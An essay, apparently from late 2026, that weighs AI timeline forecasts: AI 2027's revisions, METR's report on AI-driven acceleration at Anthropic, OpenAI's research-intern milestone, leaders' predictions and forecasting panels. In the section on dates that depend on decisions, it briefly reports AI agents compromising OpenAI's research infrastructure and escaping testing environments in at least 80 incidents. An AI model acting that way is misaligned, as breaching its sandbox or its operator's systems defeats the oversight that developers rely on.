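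AI 2027 mistakenly published a time-horizon curve that its model had not produced. Actual progress on time horizons was 4% faster than a central trajectory from the model at the scenario's pace, but only 66% as fast as the published curve. The estimate of overall progress relative to the scenario's pace also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gives 75%. The authors preferred the lower range.

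If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, counted from April 2025, the events it sets in 2027, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but the authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to add up to a year. Even if the scenario is a third too fast, its dates are off by only a year or two because they were so near. The same proportional error in a forecast for 2045 would be about ten years.

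### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the authors' model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November it had moved to 2035, after early results from the new model. In 2026 the authors moved their forecasts earlier, as their medians for the Automated Coder show.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
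|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and new models had kept up with it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one, based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on the trend. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

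By August the authors estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Yet a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues put that chance at 35% to 65%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was a report that METR published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

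METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

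When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals'.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

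Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions cover the reasons for the 80% guess and the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the report that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

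### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Researchers control only part of what drives AI progress, so to double the overall pace they must more than double the pace of that part. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate. She now works at METR but took no part in the study. If training compute supplies a third of the normal growth in effective compute and keeps growing at its usual pace, software must improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If compute supplies half, software must improve three times as fast.

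Software progress needs both researchers and computers to run their experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't grow faster, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be sped up four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so she settles on a very rough estimate of ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported twelve.

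Lifland and colleagues started from the same estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, it adds about 0.7 to the normal rate, so they worked with a 1.7-fold speed-up. This was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

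| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The table's four rows are not fully independent evidence, because every method relies on data from one company.

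The last row needs care because it keeps only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, a few unusual ones in which most things happen fast. Those are the right ones to keep if the model is sound. But the model gave that estimate such a low probability that the result is also a reason to think the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide. The authors looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a more modest speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

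### Was it AI, or more computers?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings and then changed his mind. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

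If research compute were twice its usual level, software would improve 1.37 times as fast with no extra help from AI, and overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic must have added compute, because researchers can use more of it when AI makes them more productive. He estimates that, with that added compute, AI directly accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

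He infers this from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for the compute it actually added. AI also arguably deserves some credit for compute that was worth buying only because AI had sped up the researchers. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a speed-up caused by better AI can help produce still better AI and so a further speed-up, whereas a company has to pay for every additional experiment.

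Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also doubts that researchers have become close to seven or twelve times faster. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour seven times as fast is equivalent to having 10.8 times the compute (7 to the power 0.55 ÷ 0.45). Anthropic would then rather lose 91% of its research compute than give up its latest models, which Tadepalli finds unbelievable. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the latest AI instead of returning to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

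OpenAI's figure can't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong, because it measures only the gain over an already capable model and comes from a different company than theirs. But asking people what they would give up is probably more reliable than polling them by having them click an emoji to choose a multiple, which is how Anthropic's staff arrived at twelve.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the forecasts with records of real work. He finds that an extrapolation from METR's data gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

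This is good evidence that AI is far less reliable on messy work than on tests. It is weaker evidence about the most AI can do, partly because some tasks in a company's records may be impossible. If a quarter of the requests were too confused for anyone to complete, no AI could succeed on more than 75% of the set. Naam's comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind and may be ahead of the other two.

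### Would an AI researcher master everything else?

Tadepalli's more basic objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. METR studied the automation of AI research, but AGI also has to do well in law, medicine and management. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI research may soon be automated, but they doubt that this will carry over to other fields, where developers would still need to collect data that is slow and expensive to gather. Tadepalli finds this view plausible but has not made up his mind. He argues that the METR report offers no evidence about it, so the report should not change the mind of anyone who already held it.

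The authors' model treats getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as another research problem. That could be right, since better researchers might find ways to learn a new field from far less data, much as people do. But the evidence on tasks without checkable answers is discouraging. Newsroom America reports that the models in METR's November update were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that training by reward is hard to apply to choices such as a new research direction. Choosing a direction is part of research taste, so this weakness could delay the automation of AI research as well as the progress that follows it.

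The forecast depends heavily on the chance that abilities carry over. If a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and a 75% chance of then leading to Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year, the combined chance is 45%, which is within the authors' range. If the second figure is 25%, the combined chance is 15%.

Observers who share much of the authors' outlook have not endorsed their dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who a year earlier couldn't say how long continual learning would take, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

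### AI 2027 as a roadmap

The path consists of specific milestones, each with a definition that a company could apply to itself. The definitions describe results, with little explanation of how to achieve them. Tadepalli asks whether the steps would be enough. Reaching the third milestone would be AGI by definition, but automating coding and AI research may not lead to it.

Developers have a fairly well-known way to take the first step, which is to keep training larger models on coding tasks that a computer can check. Nobody has a comparable method for research taste, or for whatever is missing after that. John McCarthy argued that discoveries cannot be scheduled, and *AI 2027* in effect proposes to first build an AI that can make them. This is a better answer than any earlier plan had, but it leaves the later steps unspecified, and their dates depend on how fast an AI that doesn't yet exist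 would work them out.

*AI 2027* does best on the fourth test. Its authors attached dates and numbers to dozens of predictions, published a spreadsheet of the results and reported their own graphing error. But the current forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the leading companies agreed to a pause in mid-2027, a missed date would not show whether the forecasts had been wrong.

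### Responsive or unstable?

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but if they can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. Lifland moved his median for AGI four years later in 2025, and the authors moved their dates earlier three times in 2026, so their revisions have gone in both directions. This is also evidence against the suspicion that they choose early dates to support their calls for a pause, because they were already warning of the dangers in 2025, when their dates were moving later.

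The authors made some revisions in response to news about AI, such as the faster trend in time horizons. In others, they corrected their model or replaced one uncertain judgement with another, as when they cut the required time horizon from three years to one. This second kind of revision shows that the earlier dates were less well founded than they looked.

The November revision could be either kind. A surprise with a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 forecasts, so one doesn't prove the model was bad. But Mowshowitz argues that this one was avoidable, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months, and six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If he is right, the authors reacted too little before November. Tadepalli argues that they reacted too much in November, and he finds it suspicious that they changed their dates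 so quickly after METR's report but gave less weight to evidence pointing the other way.

The size of the swings is the most useful part of the record for a reader choosing between 2027 and 2040. In twelve months, well-informed people using an explicit model moved their dates by several years, so the latest date could easily move by several more. This forecast can be tested soon. The authors' central expectation will have been wrong if, by the end of 2027, no company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones and nobody has deliberately slowed development.

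## The dates AI companies set for themselves

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast what AI companies will build, but the companies also publish their own dates. Their leaders know about unreleased models and can direct money and staff towards a deadline, but they also gain from sounding confident. OpenAI is the clearest case, because it has set deadlines for two stages, published figures on its progress and declared one stage complete.

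### OpenAI's intern and OpenAI's researcher

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the date for the researcher, according to The Information. Both dates are for systems that work on AI research, not for AGI, though OpenAI hopes the researcher will help build better systems.

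On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this standard before it saw the results. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern in similar terms in March.

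The definition is easy to satisfy, however. It sets no minimum success rate, so a system that usually fails at three-day tasks could still qualify. It also allows human help. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

In a second report, in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed without any intervention. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The hours show how long a person would need for each task.

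| Research task | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

These tasks take a working day at most, whereas the definition mentions a few days. When tasks became about twice as long, success fell from 46% to 35%, or to about 76% of its previous level. If it fell by the same proportion with each further doubling, agents would complete about 20% of 24-hour tasks (three working days) unaided:

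0.35 × 0.76² = 0.20

This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that OpenAI's claim depends heavily on the words "under human direction". It does not show whether a human intern would do better. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. He is well placed to judge, but his employer's target was at stake.

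The improvement since March also has two possible causes. The agents may have become better, or, as OpenAI warned, its researchers may have changed which tasks they give them. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If a quarter of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, the overall success rate is 38.5%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the monitoring share to three quarters, the rate rises to 65.5%, even though the agents are no better.

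### What the researcher would have to add

Descriptions of the 2028 researcher differ in how much it would do alone. OpenAI describes a system that works "under human supervision". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes one that handles entire research projects autonomously. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* adds that it would generate research questions, with less human supervision than the intern. Heaven quotes Pachocki describing "a whole research lab in a data center". A system could meet OpenAI's description in March 2028 and still fall far short of Pachocki's.

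Recent progress on well-defined tasks is fast enough for the deadline. The ratio of successes to failures on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85 between March and October, a factor of about 2.9. If the ratio kept growing at that rate for another 17 months, the success rate would reach about 92% in March 2028. The same calculation for four-to-eight-hour tasks also gives about 92%.

But an agent that completed all of these tasks would still need somebody to choose them. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), staff whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped to produce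 key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas. These remarks suggest that agents are catching up, but they include no measurement that could be extrapolated to 2028.

### Six other forecasts

Two public lists grade other forecasts by company leaders. On the forum LessWrong, the writer jessicata collects and evaluates AI predictions every year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a running record of prominent ones.

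| Forecast | Deadline | Result at the deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025: AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed | True of some leading engineers |
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed, or mostly so | True in some fields, false in others |
| Altman, 2025: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger | True inside OpenAI |
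| Musk, 2025: digital superintelligence, "next year for sure" if not this year | End of 2026 | – | Not reached |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI makes "very small discoveries" | 2026 | – | Exceeded |
| Anthropic, 2025: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | – | Still open |

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expected his forecast about code to come true within three to six months. Both lists count it as wrong, but readers of jessicata's list disagreed about whether he meant all lines of code, including millions of useless lines churned out by a program, or only code that companies use. One reader thought the second meaning, which sets a harder test, was more likely because Amodei had been talking about jobs. Another linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic. In 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to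 AI, so he seems to have predicted the right trend but expected it too soon.

Even a correct forecast would have meant less for jobs than many people assumed. Suppose an engineer spends a third of the week writing code, and AI does 90% of it without taking any of the engineer's time. The week's work then takes 30% less time, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as fast, not ten times.

The graders differ slightly on Musk's 2024 forecast. The Ledger records a plain miss, while jessicata calls it "mostly false" because AI's abilities are so uneven. AI has arguably caught up with the forecast since then, at least in mathematics, if intelligence means skill at hard intellectual problems, but not if it means the ability to handle whatever comes up.

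In 2025, Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". He clearly meant at everything, since Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, AI still does many ordinary jobs worse than people.

A missed date doesn't prove that a forecaster's odds were wrong unless the forecaster claimed certainty, as Musk did when he said "for sure."

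Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. A single useful agent would fulfill the first part of this prediction, and because he wrote "might", it would be hard to fault him even if both parts failed. The second part can be tested, and the Ledger's verdict makes sense if that part is what counts. At OpenAI itself, the agents' total running time was below the staff's working time before June 2026, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long.

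OpenAI's forecast for discoveries, by contrast, was too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The remaining forecast, from Anthropic, is that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. AI has met the intellectual standard in mathematics, but the forecast requires it in most disciplines. The best public models complete 27-hour tasks half the time, which covers days but not weeks.

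A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that Anthropic had promised less than it seemed to. On this reading, AI only has to do what prize winners could do in days or perhaps weeks, while the discoveries that win prizes take years. A grader using this standard could plausibly count the forecast as correct in early 2027, but almost certainly not if they expected prize-winning discoveries in most sciences. Amodei also thought AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was quite likely within two to three years, and jessicata lists that forecast under 2028.

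### Inside knowledge or the value of a bold date

Company leaders may give early dates because they have seen models that nobody else has. If so, their advantage should be greatest in forecasts for the next few months, which concern models that already exist, and should fade in forecasts several years out. OpenAI's intern fits this pattern, since the company met its 11-month deadline, at least by its own definition. So does an episode earlier in 2026, when the year's largest mathematical results followed a report in The Decoder that Pachocki had called progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. METR's report on Anthropic also showed faster progress than most outsiders had expected.

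Amodei's forecast about code fits this explanation least well. He was wrong even though the forecast covered at most six months and concerned the task his company's models were best known for, and even though he could see how his own engineers worked. The forecast about small discoveries shows that insiders can also be too cautious, which is hard to explain by a wish to impress.

Bold dates are valuable to a company. Altman announced the dates for the intern and the researcher on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that, as Bellan notes, opened new opportunities to raise capital. The timing doesn't prove that he chose the dates for investors, since companies naturally describe their plans when they restructure. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that Altman also publicized the result, telling an audience of software developers in September that OpenAI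 had reached its goal. Early dates can also help with hiring, because ambitious researchers want to be where the important work happens.

Demis Hassabis gives later dates than Altman or Amodei, though he also runs a leading AI company. This suggests that running such a company doesn't by itself lead someone to give a very early date. But Google can pay for his research from its other businesses, so he depends less on persuading investors. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the dates differ because of investor pressure or because the three men judge AI progress differently.

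A listener can discount a leader's date without deciding that the leader is insincere. Suppose the listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks company leaders would announce an early date 80% of the time if AGI were that close and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement benefits them either way. The announcement should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to only 36%. It would be stronger evidence if leaders sometimes gave late dates when the evidence supported them.

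The grades are weak evidence about company leaders in general. The Ledger records the most attention-grabbing predictions, and people who expect slow progress seldom make those. It had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, of which one had come true. One of the five came from Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years.

### How a target can bring itself about

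A company that announces a date can then work towards it. According to Heaven, OpenAI made the automated researcher its "North Star" and combined its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability to pursue that goal. The company also gave its staff very large amounts of AI to use. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Emberson estimated that coding-agent use at OpenAI had recently been doubling roughly every month.

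Moore's Law was partly self-fulfilling in much the same way. A target helps most when the work mainly lacks money and attention. OpenAI could buy more computing power for its agents and train them on more research tasks, and both probably helped it reach the intern stage on time. If the researcher stage requires a discovery about how to teach good judgement, the target may attract more people to the problem, but it can't determine when they will solve it.

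Setting a target can also distort the measurement. Staff who know that the company counts completed tasks have a reason to delegate tasks that agents can complete. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, but the changes in its mix of tasks would look the same either way.

### Dates that depend on decisions

Even if OpenAI could build an automated researcher by March 2028, it might decide not to. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules in September, on the same weekend as the announcement about the intern. Leaders of other AI companies also proposed slowdowns that autumn. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it finds an unacceptable safety risk.

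OpenAI has already paused training once, briefly. On 20 July 2026, it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks make little difference to a 29-month plan, but regular pauses could delay it much more. If OpenAI waited three months before training each of its next three generations of models, and all other work stopped during the waits, a goal for March 2028 would move to December 2028.

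Restricting one model may delay a company's research much less than it delays that model. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure computers because of their possible hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power that researchers used for experiments on Astra fell by 59%, but they offset about 85% of the drop by using other models more.

People outside the company can also affect the date. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

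Pachocki's call for a slowdown is some evidence that he believes his own dates, because someone who only wanted to attract investors would have little reason to ask for rules that could delay the product. It isn't conclusive, since warning that a technology is powerful also advertises it. The slowdowns also make the forecast harder to grade. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI may have failed to build one, chosen to wait or obeyed an order to stop. Readers can tell which only if the company says when and why it paused, as it did in July.

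### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's roadmap lists two milestones, the intern and the researcher, but few of the steps between them. Reaching both would not be enough for AGI. The company would have to rely on its automated researcher to work out the rest, as in *AI 2027*.

Developers knew broadly how to build the intern, by training larger models on tasks whose results a computer can check. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable method for choosing research questions. It also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

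Both stages have dates, so the plan looks strong on the fourth test. But Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI graded its own work against a goal and a definition it had chosen itself. An AI system decided which tasks had succeeded. In the September charts, OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Outsiders don't have the tasks, so they can't repeat the count.

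Some of the other figures measure activity, not results. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, according to The Rundown AI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an earlier figure of this kind measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, noticed that code per contributor had risen steeply in the November report while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The agents may be writing code that adds little, or the researchers may have run out of computing power for experiments.

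Anthropic measures something different, so its figures don't help settle the matter. It estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate.

An outside test gives less favourable results than either company's data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a new evaluation by Epoch AI. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have an intern, since an intern automates only part of the work, but it shows that the researcher was still some way off in 2026.

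OpenAI still publishes more than its rivals, and Naam credits it with setting the standard for openness. The company could make the remaining deadline much easier to judge by stating now what share of research projects the researcher must complete, how long the projects may be and how much help the researcher may have. Outside evaluators could then choose the projects in March 2028.

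## Forecasting panels scored against events of 2025 and 2026

Anyone can check a forecast that comes with a precise question, a probability and a deadline, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its count of successful tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected thousands of such forecasts about AI, through a tournament in 2022 and a panel that began in 2025, and asked both groups about AGI. None of the AGI dates has arrived yet, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be scored, and most of those about AI's abilities predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. It is much less clear how much these errors should change anyone's forecast for AGI.

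### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months and closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and then joined teams that mixed the two groups before forecasting again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

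The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations. For questions that would take decades to settle, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This encourages careful work, but it can't correct a mistake the forecasters all share.

Because AGI has no agreed test, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers.

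| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Five AI experts are too few to represent a field. Their disagreement also tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters moved closer together.

A follow-up survey shows that forecasters did not hold these numbers firmly. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% by 2070. When later asked about AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. The definitions differ, which may explain part of the gap, but their answers about economic growth were inconsistent even on a single definition. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than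 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure should be at least as large as the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

### The panel's date for AGI

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask the same people new questions every month. Its 339 experts include much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, who are the largest group at 119 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.

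When a survey draws a new sample each time, it is hard to tell whether its results changed because people changed their minds or because different people replied. Sarma and colleagues think that surveying the same people again may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition of AGI covers nearly all non-physical professional work but no physical work. The median expert gave 80%. If the panel does come to agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

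Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The median expert's answers imply that the overall chance of AGI passes 50% in about 2057. If the chance starts at zero in 2026 and rises evenly between the dates in the table, it reaches about 15% within 10 years (2036) and 24% within 15 years (2041), so the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates is less than 10%. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what a typical panellist would have answered.

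Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. In 2022, they had forecast "advanced AI" for 2060, while the experts had forecast it for 2046. That milestone included passing a two-hour Turing test and quickly learning a difficult video game. The questions are too different to compare the dates directly, but the change in which group gave the earlier date suggests that superforecasters have moved further than the experts.

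Answers to a repeated question support this. The institute asked twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of the panel's early results needed correcting. Panellists had read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a world closest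 to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance to progress levelling off near its current state.

The question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panellist is certain that AI in 2030 will outdo programmers but won't have cured any diseases, and she thinks 23% of her colleagues would choose the rapid scenario to describe that. She would answer 23% even though she has no doubt about what AI will be able to do.

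Readers also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher, and that there was no option for someone who expected AI to stall. A member of the research team replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower. That is a fair defence, but it makes the 28% hard to interpret. Late in 2025 the institute changed its wording to say the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

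The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panellists will think in future, but it doesn't have this flaw because the answer is the probability that more than half of them will agree.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been answered. Four of these were about AI abilities. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

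| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress on all four. But the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

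Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

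### The panel's forecasts against 2026

Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with the results. The table also includes figures from the institute's reports.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with known answers) | Median expert: 75% by end of 2030. Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
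| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030. Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours at end of 2026. Superforecasters: 3.5 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion at end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

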